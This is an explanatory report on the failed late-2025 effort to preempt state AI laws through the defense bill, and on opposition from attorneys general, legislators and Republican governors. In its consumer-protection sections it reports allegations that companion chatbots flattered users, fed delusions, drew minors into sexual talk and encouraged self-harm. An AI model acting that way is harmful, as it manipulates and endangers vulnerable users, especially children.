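# State officials' opposition to preempting state AI laws through the 2025 defense bill

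## What did House leaders want to add to the defense bill?

In November 2025, Republican leaders in the US House of Representatives tried to add a provision to the annual defense bill that would block state laws on artificial intelligence. State attorneys general (each state's chief legal officer, who enforces its consumer-protection laws), state legislators and several Republican governors objected. In December, Congress passed the defense bill without the provision.

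House leaders never published the text of their November proposal, which makes it hard to describe. The closest public text is a measure that failed in the summer of 2025, which exists in several versions. Many people who argued about the November proposal clearly had the earlier measure in mind.

### Preemption and moratorium

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, or courts can find that preemption is implied, according to *Federal Preemption* (2019), a primer by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The 2025 proposals called for express preemption.

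A moratorium is a form of preemption that bars states from enforcing their AI laws for a set time, whether or not federal rules replace them. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, distinguishes the two more sharply. It treats preemption as replacing a state law with a federal one, and a moratorium as suspending the state's authority without necessarily putting anything in its place. If an algorithm rejected a job applicant, preemption would leave her with a federal protection, perhaps weaker than the state one, while a moratorium without federal rules would leave her with no AI-specific protection until it expired. The think tank opposed both and preferred a federal floor, a national minimum standard that states may exceed.

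### Why the defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets US defense policy each year and authorizes programs, but it does not fund them. Congress has enacted an NDAA for 64 consecutive fiscal years, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites that record as one reason lawmakers so often attach bills that belong to other committees. A standalone preemption bill would need its own floor time and its own majority, but one attached to the NDAA could pass along with military programs that few members want to vote down.

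By November, the usual opportunities to amend the NDAA were over. The House had passed its version on September 10 by 231 votes to 196 (Bloomberg Government, *Must-Pass Defense Policy Bill in Flux in Congress*, 2025), and the Senate had passed its own on October 9 by 77 to 20 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2026 NDAA*). Neither version contained AI preemption, according to MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that opposed the measure.

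House leaders could still add preemption to the compromise text. Negotiators, mostly from the two Armed Services committees, reconcile the House and Senate versions in private, and each chamber then votes on the result. Late additions are common at this stage. The 2025 negotiations also produced new powers against drones at sporting events, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate sends annual defense bill to Trump's desk before Christmas*. Adding AI preemption this way meant there would be no hearing on the clause and no public draft before the final bill appeared. It also made the defense committees, which had no particular stake in AI law, an obstacle.

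### The summer moratorium

The earlier attempt began in the House's version of the 2025 budget bill, which passed by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The clause, archived in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws, as the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, but they would have had little reason to do so without being able to enforce them.

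The clause's definitions were broad. An "automated decision system" included any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that issued a score or recommendation to materially influence a human decision. In California alone, the clause would have stopped enforcement of more than 20 laws from the previous year, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025).

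The House added an exemption to the moratorium for provisions whose violation carries a criminal penalty. A second exemption is harder to state, and much of the later argument depends on it. Supporters said the moratorium did not cover laws of general applicability, which apply to all conduct of a kind, such as fraud, whether or not AI is involved. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* included unfair and deceptive practices law, civil rights law and court-made common law in this class. IAPP's *Policy analysis US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* likewise concluded that the ban appeared designed to avoid technology-neutral laws.

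The House wording supports that reading less well than one would expect. To qualify, a law had to meet three conditions, with an "and" between them:

- Its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline procedures such as permitting in a way that helps AI's adoption.
- It places no substantive requirement on AI systems, unless federal law imposes the same requirement, or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same manner on other systems with comparable functions.
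- Any fee or bond is reasonable, cost-based and equal for AI and comparable systems.

A state fraud statute can meet the second and third conditions but not the first, because its purpose is not to help AI spread. Read literally, then, the exemption did not protect ordinary consumer-protection laws. Without an express exemption, defenders of such a law would have had to argue that a general ban on fraud does not "regulate" AI systems. That is a decent argument, and courts might well have accepted it.

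By late June, the Senate drafts had changed this by treating general applicability as a ground for exemption in its own right, according to *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary by Arnold and Bullock (2025) for the Institute for Law & AI. Bullock (2025) wrote in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* that the term covers laws that do not single out AI, but that experts disagree about its meaning beyond that. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for instance, forbids unauthorized copying of an artist's voice by any technology, but legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made such copying easy. Bullock found no case law that would settle whether the act is generally applicable.

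Because a budget bill may contain only provisions that concern spending and revenue, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to a federal broadband program. His first version would have kept states that regulate AI out of a $42 billion fund, and a revision confined the penalty to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Cruz's committee called the revised pause voluntary because a state that declined the new money would not have to meet the conditions, according to its statement in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*. Democrats answered that the wording still let the Commerce Department extend the penalty to the existing broadband money. The Senate text also dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws. The Center for American Progress objected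 to this change because states were using criminal law against AI-generated child abuse images.

On June 29 Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium, announced a compromise. It cut the term to five years and exempted laws on child online safety, rights over a person's voice and likeness, and unfair or deceptive acts and practices (UDAP), according to the text Cantwell's office quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. UDAP laws are the attorneys general's main consumer-protection tool. But the exemption applied only if a law placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock thought this condition probably defeated the exemption's purpose, since the burden of a law like the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies. Blackburn withdrew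 her support the next day.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ten-year moratorium from the bill. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, and Cruz himself voted to strike it, as MeriTalk reported in *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*.

Opponents have quoted that number ever since, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Cruz said that the compromise could have "passed easily" had Blackburn stayed with it, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. He had reasons to say so, but the Center for American Progress, which had none, also denied that almost all senators oppose a ban on state AI laws. It blamed the drafting and the awkward changes needed to fit the budget rules. Once the deal had collapsed, a senator who favored preemption gained nothing by joining the losing side.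 The vote is good evidence that the Senate would not accept that text at that moment, but it does not show how many senators would have opposed a better-drafted ban.

### November 17 to 20

On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told the Washington outlet Punchbowl News that House leaders were looking to add preemption of state AI laws to the NDAA. President Donald Trump backed the idea on Truth Social the next day, asking for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Press accounts give two wordings of his message. Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025) quotes a version that ends with an assurance that a federal standard could protect children and prevent censorship. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) quotes a version that warns about China and includes the instruction "Put it in the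 NDAA, or pass a separate Bill".

By Thursday, November 20, several proposals were circulating in Washington, and a draft executive order against state AI laws had leaked. Sources told Axios that everything was still in flux (*Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws*, 2025). The story called the effort a long shot because the leaders of both Armed Services committees were wary of putting AI language in their bill. Both chambers hoped to vote in December, which gave supporters a few weeks.

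Scalise and Cruz circulated proposed language on Capitol Hill, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led the late push, Birnbaum and Sheehey reported in *Tech industry drive to block state AI laws hits wall in Congress*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had all argued for a federal standard that would override state rules, saying that AI is a national market, that 50 sets of rules slow American companies down, and that China gains from the delay. The American Innovators Network, a startup group quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* during the summer fight, said that startups on "a paper-thin budget" could not afford to comply with a patchwork of differing state rules. Trump also complained that some states were trying to write diversity ideology into AI models. Cruz had maintained in the summer that technology-neutral consumer-protection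 laws would stay in force. By their own account, the supporters wanted to replace state AI rules with national ones, or to pause the state rules, but not to end all law that touches AI.

### The missing text

House leaders did not publish a draft or summary of the measure, or say how long it would last. On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the NDAA "wasn't the best place" for it. That same day, *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025), in the conservative Daily Signal, still described the precise language as unknown. *Scalise* (2025), published by Broadband Breakfast two days later, did not report the text either.

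Reporters learned about the proposals largely from unnamed sources, and their accounts suggest there was more than one draft. Axios heard about proposals ranging from a limited form of preemption to language modeled on California's major new AI law. A federal version of that law would have kept much of its substance, making it nearly the opposite of a ban on state laws with no federal replacement. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) described a provision to preempt "some state laws", with New York and California as the main concern. Birnbaum and Sheehey reported that some proposals paired preemption with a narrow set of federal standards. There is little on the record beyond Senate Majority Leader John Thune's remark on December 2 that the White House was looking for something "that works but preserves states' rights".

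Opponents mostly argued against a simpler measure than the one House leaders wanted to add. On November 20, Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren urged fellow Democrats not to give the industry a "multi-year holiday from state oversight". A November 26 letter to congressional leaders from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) opposed any effort to "reintroduce a sweeping moratorium", and state legislators wrote of a "blanket prohibition". Some press coverage also described a simpler measure. Belanger (2025), in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, wrote that it would stop states from passing AI laws for a decade. The House's summer text set that duration, but no public document gave one for the November version.

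The assumption was a reasonable guess. Cruz had promised to revive his proposal, and Quinlan understood Scalise to be reintroducing a ban on enforcement. One of the circulating drafts may have been such a ban. But there were also reasons to expect something different. The budget bill had needed only a simple majority in the Senate, while the NDAA would need 60 votes, including some Democrats, which favored a milder text. Because the budget rules no longer applied, drafters could also have written real federal standards, or made the measure harsher than Cruz's last version by dropping the link to broadband money and binding every state directly.

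Any claim that the NDAA provision would have voided a particular state law is an inference, usually from the summer text. So is the supporters' assurance that general consumer-protection law was safe. An attorney general could not tell whether she could still sue a chatbot company under her state's UDAP law without seeing the exemptions, and none were available in November.

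## What did the attorneys general and state legislators tell Congress?

Within eight days of Scalise's announcement, state officials had sent congressional leaders at least three letters opposing the idea. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, wrote on November 21, a group of state legislators on November 24, and 36 attorneys general together on November 25. *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025), from the North Carolina Department of Justice, cited "public reporting" that lawmakers might put a ban into the defense bill. Jackson, who heads that department, was one of the joint letter's leaders. The strength of the officials' arguments depends on what such a ban would have exempted.

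### Thirty-six attorneys general

The nonpartisan National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) sent the joint letter. Democrats Letitia James of New York and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina led it with Republicans Derek Brown of Utah and John Formella of New Hampshire. The signers came from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories (American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands).

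Published counts of the signers vary. Reuters, in a story carried by Insurance Journal, reported 35 states and the District, which is the right total if the territories are counted as states. MLex's *State AI law ban would put US behind, AGs tell Congress* (2025) reports that Connecticut's attorney general announced 37 signers. *AGs Urge Congress To Reject Trump's Ban On State AI Laws* (Riley, 2025) counts 32 states, which matches the press release from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). That release lists Nevada, but a second NAAG page (2025) lists Nebraska instead. Jackson's office also lists Nevada, so the most likely explanation is that someone typed NE for NV.

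In May, 40 attorneys general signed a similar letter against the summer moratorium, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*. Four fewer signed the November letter, but not every attorney general who didn't sign supported preemption. Colorado's Phil Weiser, for example, opposed a broad moratorium in a letter of his own.

Eighteen states did not sign, assuming Nevada is identified correctly. Kentucky, Florida and Texas were among them, but all three later sued chatbot companies under their ordinary laws, which suggests that an attorney general could worry about chatbots without joining a campaign against preemption.

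### The state legislators

Counts of the signatures on the legislators' letter also differ. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, ARI's announcement, gives a headline figure of 290, but its party breakdown (176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, from 43 states) adds up to 280. MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025) also gave 280 on the day of release. ARI may have collected more signatures afterwards, but 280 is the safer figure because the party breakdown supports it.

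In June, 260 state legislators signed a letter against the summer moratorium. They came from all 50 states and included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat, led the letter, which ARI organized with several other groups, including Common Sense and Encode.

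| | June 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 260 | 280 |
| Republicans | 130 (50%) | 103 (37%) |
| Democrats | 129 (50%) | 176 (63%) |
| Independents | 1 | 1 |
| States | 50 | 43 |

The second letter therefore had more signers but was less evenly bipartisan. The totals are not evidence that Trump's endorsement of preemption kept Republicans from signing, because they don't show whether June's Republican signers declined to sign again or the organizers reached different people.

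The letters show that the objection came from both parties and most of the country, but they don't show what the typical state legislator thought. The United States has roughly 7,400 state legislators, and fewer than one in twenty signed the November letter, which an advocacy group had circulated.

### The consumer-protection argument

The attorneys general granted that AI could improve health care, public safety and education, but they objected because of harms that state enforcers were already seeing. Jackson's office listed scams in which a caller imitates a grandchild in trouble, chatbots that feed the delusions of vulnerable users, and chatbots that hold inappropriate conversations with children or encourage them to hurt themselves. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* quotes the signers on AI tools "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways". The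 legislators also cited online risks to young people and scams against the elderly, along with problems facing workers and artists.

Children were also central to the summer campaign. Guffey warned then that children would die if states could not regulate AI, and cited a Florida teenager who died by suicide after heavy use of an AI companion, according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. Guffey also promised to respond to a moratorium by passing AI rules in South Carolina just to test it in court.

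To show what a ban would put at risk, the attorneys general pointed to laws that states had already passed. NAAG's summary lists laws against:

- sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings)
- deception of voters and consumers
- rent-setting by algorithm
- spam calls and texts

It also lists laws that require disclosure when a person is dealing with AI and laws that protect people's identities in endorsements and AI-generated content. Twenty states had comprehensive privacy laws, most of which let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions.

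A moratorium would not have affected all the laws on NAAG's list equally. A law requiring a chatbot to identify itself singles out AI, so an exemption for laws of general applicability would not protect it. A limit on spam calls that applies regardless of the technology would probably remain in force. The privacy laws are harder to classify because a general statute may contain a clause about automated decisions, and a court might have to separate that clause from the rest. The list is good evidence that states had been actively legislating, but reading it as a list of laws that any moratorium would suspend overstates the loss.

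The signers mainly objected that Congress would take protections away without replacing them. Jackson said that Congress cannot "fail to create real safeguards and then block the states". The legislators had made the same point in June, citing Congress's years of failure to act on privacy and the harms of social media. According to the National Law Review's *State Lawmakers Oppose Proposed 10 Year Freeze on AI Laws + Regulations* (2025), they also warned that the summer text would reach well beyond AI developers and affect laws on patient protection and state technology purchases.

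This complaint is strong against a moratorium alone but much weaker against preemption paired with federal rules, which some of the November drafts reportedly included. Federal law also already covered some AI harms. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate deepfakes of a person without consent, if done to cause harm. Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025), in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, found that federal lending and employment discrimination laws also cover decisions made with algorithms. Jackson's office claimed only that Congress had not enacted "comprehensive protections".

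The attorneys general did not agree on what Congress should do instead. Bonta signed the joint letter, but in a separate letter he also asked that any federal AI law be a floor that leaves states free to go further (California Attorney General, 2025). In response to the economic argument for preemption, he noted that California regulates technology and is still home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies. This shows that regulation and a large AI industry can coexist, though most of the companies were there before the AI rules. He also asked Congress to keep the NDAA for national defense.

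Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser accepted much of the case for preemption. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he wrote that differing state laws risked "a patchwork quilt of obligations", and he named Colorado's own AI law as one that burdened businesses. He would have let a robust federal law displace state rules in most areas, provided that state attorneys general could enforce it. He rejected a long, ill-defined moratorium with no federal framework behind it. Bonta's federal floor would let California keep its stricter rules, whereas Weiser's plan would displace many of them but leave the state's attorney general the power to sue. The joint letter was compatible with both men's views only because it asked Congress for "a substantive effort" without specifying the content.

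### Would residents have been left unprotected?

Supporters of a moratorium denied that it would leave states powerless. The American Innovators Network, a startup group, argued in a fact sheet from the summer fight, *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward*, that states could still enforce laws that protect consumers and would lose only laws controlling how companies design and train AI models. The libertarian Cato Institute argued that existing laws already deal with many of the risks. It quoted Rohit Chopra, a former head of the federal consumer finance agency, who said in 2023 that existing laws have no exemption for AI.

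In the grandparent scam, a caller clones a teenager's voice to get money from her grandmother. Brennen and colleagues rightly point out that this is fraud, which is illegal with or without AI. A state that lost every AI statute could still prosecute the caller, though finding him would be the bigger difficulty. A law requiring the makers of voice-cloning tools to build in safeguards might help the state find him, but a moratorium would block such a law.

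Companion chatbots are a better test because the company itself supplies the harmful product. Suppose a 13-year-old spends weeks talking to a chatbot that poses as a friend, turns the conversation sexual and encourages her to hurt herself. Her parents complain to the state attorney general.

Under a UDAP law, the attorney general would compare what the company told its customers with what the product did. If the company advertised an app as safe while knowing it was not, she could sue for deception. She could also argue that marketing such a product to children at all is an unfair practice. If she won, a court could order the company to stop and, in many states, impose civil penalties.

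Kentucky brought almost exactly this case on January 8, 2026, when its attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets users talk to invented characters. It was the first chatbot-harm suit by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Coleman alleged in his *Complaint* (2026) that the company called child safety a "top priority" while its chatbots drew minors into sexual conversations, encouraged self-harm and posed as psychologists. The company had announced in October 2025 that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18, but Coleman alleged that a child could get around this by entering a false birthdate.

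Coleman sued under Kentucky's consumer protection act, its data protection act and other state laws, and asked the court to bar future deceptive or unfair practices, according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026). His claims are still allegations and the law may not support them, but he evidently did not think he needed a chatbot statute to sue.

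On December 9, 2025, two weeks after the NAAG letter to Congress, attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Bloomberg Government reported 42 signers. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2025), they described chatbots that flatter users, confirm their delusions and groom children, and warned that the companies might already be breaking state law. They cited duties to warn users of risks, avoid selling defective products, refrain from unfair or deceptive practices and protect children's privacy online. They added that encouraging someone to commit a crime is itself a crime in many states. The attorneys general of Alabama, Alaska, Arkansas, Florida, Iowa and West Virginia signed this letter but not the one to Congress.

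The December letter weakens the claim that a moratorium would have left residents with no legal protection. If general laws already cover harmful chatbots, a moratorium that exempted those laws would have left the attorneys general with substantial powers to act.

But the same letter shows where general law falls short. Its signers asked the companies to commit by January 16, 2026, to 16 safeguards, including safety tests before release, a constant on-screen warning, independent audits and a public log of incidents. The attorneys general had to ask because UDAP laws do not normally impose such duties in advance. Brennen and colleagues, writing about lending, call these laws "typically reactive", since they require no audits or impact assessments and may not be enforceable until someone has been harmed. Jackson and Brown had formed an AI task force in November to identify safeguards developers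 should follow, but its recommendations would face the same limit unless a legislature wrote them into law.

An AI-specific law can impose a duty before anyone is harmed. Utah, for example, requires businesses to disclose clearly when a consumer is dealing with an AI system. If a state also required companion chatbots to check users' ages and follow a set procedure when a user mentions suicide, its attorney general could sue over a missing procedure without waiting for a child to be hurt or proving that anyone was deceived. The signers of the November letter appear to have shared this view. According to Kelley Drye's account, they wrote that "narrowly tailored" AI laws "complement longstanding" UDAP laws.

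The table shows how a moratorium with a plain exemption for laws of general applicability would probably affect these powers. Its entries are inferences from the term's basic meaning, not from any November draft.

| What the attorney general wants to do | Law she would use | Under such a moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Sue over false claims that the chatbot is safe | UDAP law | Still possible |
| Sue over a defective design or a missing warning | Product liability and negligence law | Probably still possible |
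| Enforce a duty of care to children that covers online services generally | Children's design code, such as Vermont's | Probably still possible |
| Require the chatbot to disclose that it is AI | AI disclosure law | Blocked |
| Require age checks or a suicide procedure for companion chatbots | Chatbot law | Blocked |

A less clear exemption, such as the "comparable functions" test in the House's summer text, would change the upper rows. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a memo against that text, argued that the test preserved no state laws, because AI usually replaces a person and so has no comparable system. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* described the same test as a "crucial exception" that could keep general consumer-protection laws in force.

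Under the memo's broad reading, even self-driving cars that speed past schools would have immunity, and a court would probably look for a way to avoid that result. But if a company's lawyers could make the argument at all, an attorney general might have to litigate the meaning of the moratorium for a year or two before anyone considered what the chatbot did. Bullock expected even a simple exemption to lead to extensive litigation and conflicting rulings, and thought it unclear how courts would treat an older law that happens to burden AI more than other technologies. A UDAP order forcing a chatbot company to redesign its product might raise that problem.

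The June compromise between Cruz and Blackburn exempted child online safety laws by name, so even a chatbot statute might have survived if it did not unduly burden AI.

The claim that a moratorium would leave residents unprotected is too strong if the moratorium clearly exempted general laws. If it had no such exemption, the claim is close to true, at least for state law. The attorneys general had no moratorium text to read, so they reasonably argued against the worse version.

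It is harder to settle how much the loss of advance duties matters. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, and Kentucky sued more than three years later. That gap slightly overstates the advantage of AI statutes, because a legislature has to anticipate a product before it can regulate it. General law can also reach further than the word "reactive" implies. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for negligence, product liability violations and deceptive practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state's attorney general has since asked the court to stop the company from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. If a judge agreed, Florida's general law would constrain OpenAI more tightly than most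 AI statutes would.

Other states have followed. Eight attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Texas has also sued the company under state consumer-protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

A state must win its case to get an order of this kind, and the order binds only the company that lost, whereas a chatbot statute would also bind whoever bought that company's business. Character Technologies has meanwhile gone bankrupt, and on the day of the eight OpenAI suits, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in its bankruptcy case. They were concerned that the company's limits on minors' access were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks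 Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

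## Why did Republican governors oppose a measure the president backed?

Three Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Spencer Cox of Utah, opposed the plan mainly because states would lose the power to pass AI laws while Congress had passed very few of its own. The attorneys general of Florida and Arkansas did not sign the November letter to Congress, but DeSantis and Sanders attacked the plan within days of Scalise's announcement, and Cox soon joined them. The president had just asked Congress for a single federal standard. DeSantis had lost to Trump in the 2024 presidential primaries, but rivalry does not explain the opposition of Sanders, who was once Trump's press secretary, or Cox, who shares much of the White House's thinking about China.

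Seventeen Republican governors sent Congress a joint letter against the summer moratorium in June, when they could still praise Trump and blame Congress. They do not appear to have sent another in November, perhaps because Trump had endorsed preemption by November 18 and a second letter would have openly contradicted him.

### Ron DeSantis

DeSantis replied on X on the day of Trump's post, writing that taking AI regulation away from the states would be "a subsidy to Big Tech". He said it would stop states from protecting people against online censorship of political speech, apps that prey on children, violations of intellectual property, and data centers' demands on power and water. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative site that campaigns against online censorship, quoted the post at length. DeSantis also called "sneaking it into the defense bill" an insult to voters, as Nusca reported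 in *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (2025).

His four worries are not equally well founded when judged against the summer text, the only one available. A moratorium would probably have blocked new laws on children's chatbots. The censorship worry also has some basis. Florida has a law that fines platforms for removing political candidates, and a company could have argued that the moratorium covered it because platforms moderate with automated systems. Copyright is already mostly federal law, so states would mainly have lost the ability to protect a person's voice and likeness.

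Data centers are the weakest item because the summer text dealt with laws on AI models and systems, and a rule about who pays for a substation is hard to read as one of those. The White House's March 2026 proposal to Congress would have left zoning and siting to the states, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*.

DeSantis later narrowed his objection. In June 2026 he wrote that preemption "without enacting a sensible federal framework" would be an "amnesty for Big Tech", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026). That wording leaves much more room for preemption backed by real federal rules than his November post, which appealed to "self-government".

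### Sarah Huckabee Sanders and the 17 governors

"Drop the preemption plan now and protect our kids and communities," Sanders said in November, as Nusca quoted her. She had given her reasons in June, in a Washington Post op-ed and in a letter, dated the 27th, that she led for 17 Republican governors. Cox, Brian Kemp of Georgia and Kim Reynolds of Iowa signed the letter, but DeSantis and Greg Abbott of Texas did not.

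The Republican governors (2025) wrote to Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson that they backed the budget bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but could not support a provision that took away their power to protect citizens. They objected that Congress was "burying" such a change without public debate. In her op-ed, *America Can't Wait 10 Years to Regulate AI*, Sanders cited Congress's "glacial movement" on children and social media and predicted that industry lobbying would paralyze it on AI as well.

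Sanders was defending laws she had just signed. *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*, from the Arkansas Governor's Office, lists three from 2025: one on ownership of AI-generated work, one against using a person's likeness without consent, and one extending the state's law on child sexual abuse material to images made with AI. Sanders wrote that under the moratorium, states like hers could not ban AI child pornography for a decade. That overstated the effect of the House text, which exempted criminal laws, but was a fairer description of the Senate text, which had no such exemption.

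### Spencer Cox

Cox distinguished between building AI and using it. He told technology executives on December 2 that government should not tell companies how to develop their models, but that a company giving his child "a sexualized chat bot" would make it the government's business. In the speech, which Cabrera (2025) reported in *‘States must act’*, Cox also announced a state "pro-AI initiative" and a plan to spend $10 million on AI training and research. He said he would "much prefer" a Congress that could pass a bill, but that the states had to act if Congress could not function.

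A few days earlier, Cox had told Inskeep (2025) on public radio, in *Utah Gov. Spencer Cox says states should retain power to regulate AI*, that AI is a "global arms race" that the United States cannot leave to China and Russia. But he was also "very worried" about any federal incursion into state regulation. He had seen what social media did to children and expected AI to be worse.

This position is the easiest of the three to reconcile with preemption, because Congress could forbid states to regulate how companies train models and leave other state AI laws in place. Kirk Cullimore, the Republican state senator behind most of Utah's AI laws, came close to proposing that in June. He told the Deseret News that federal conditions would be appropriate if they were aimed only at "foundational regulations", meaning limits on the kind of technology companies can develop. He objected that the drafters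 had written the moratorium so broadly that it might block Utah's laws too.

### Laboratories of democracy

The governors share an argument about federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. It starts with the accountability of state legislatures. A legislature that passes a foolish chatbot law has to face the people who live under it, and those people can change it. The governors had complained that the summer provision was buried, and that complaint applied more strongly to the defense bill because the clause would have appeared so late.

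Another reason was that states could act faster than Congress. Utah passed the first state law aimed specifically at generative AI in 2024, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative there and a former Google employee, said of Congress that "they not only will not act, they can't act" (NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026)). Events have mostly supported his view. A bipartisan House proposal for a federal framework, including three years of preemption, appeared in June 2026, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), and Congress was still working on a framework in late November.

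Finally, states can test rules for one another. The phrase "laboratories of democracy" goes back to a 1932 dissent by Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that a single state could try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. Other states can watch whether companies comply with Utah's AI disclosure law, for example, and whether it makes anyone better off, then copy it, improve it or reject it. They can't learn this way if all fifty have to wait for Congress.

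The governors offered less support for this last step than for the others. In June they listed laws that states had passed, but not what those laws had achieved. And Brandeis assumed that a state's experiment would affect only that state.

### The patchwork argument

Supporters of preemption argue that one state's AI law also affects other states. A company usually sells one chatbot to the whole country, so it must either build different versions for different states or follow the strictest state's rule everywhere.

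Complying with separate state laws costs companies money, and a startup has to read the same fifty statutes as Google with far fewer lawyers. A column in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, argued that a national framework would reduce both costs and legal uncertainty. In December, Trump complained that companies would need "50 Approvals every time they want to do something", as quoted in StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*. The laws that Sanders and Cox were defending require disclosures and forbid certain images, but no company needs Arkansas's permission to release a model. Complying with fifty slightly different disclosure rules would still be a nuisance.

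One objection to the governors' position is that a large state's AI law can affect people in other states, which helps explain why, as Bloomberg Government reported, Sacks and Scalise had New York and California in mind. If a large state requires safety disclosures from AI developers, the disclosures will be public in every other state too. People in Arkansas would then be affected by a rule written by legislators they cannot vote for, so the governors' accountability argument also counts against their own position. The governors did not address this in their June letter.

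The two complaints are in tension, however. To the extent that companies follow California's rules everywhere, they already have something close to a national standard rather than fifty different sets of rules, and the dispute is over who wrote it.

The argument about China is hard to assess because it depends on the state law in question. A state that restricted the training of advanced models might slow an American company down, but it is difficult to see how an age check on companion chatbots would help Beijing. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, also doubted that Sacks could base his case on national security after pushing to loosen controls on selling Nvidia chips to China, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*.

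Cox agreed in June 2025 that "a hodgepodge" of AI laws would make the country "fall behind and we would lose this global race", the Deseret News reported. He hoped the final bill would permit "the smart type of regulation that we're doing in Utah" and prevent the bad type. But most governors presumably think their own state's regulation is the smart type, and only Congress can write a rule that separates the two for the whole country. Cox was in effect arguing for narrower preemption, though by February 2026 he was saying that regulation "should be left to the states".

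### Could Congress do it?

The governors sometimes did not separate the policy question of whether Congress should preempt state AI laws from the constitutional question of whether it can. WLRN (2025) reported that on December 4, DeSantis called a ten-year moratorium congressional overreach and possibly unconstitutional. KUER quoted Cox as predicting that if Utah acted against sexualized chatbots, "the Supreme Court is going to back me up".

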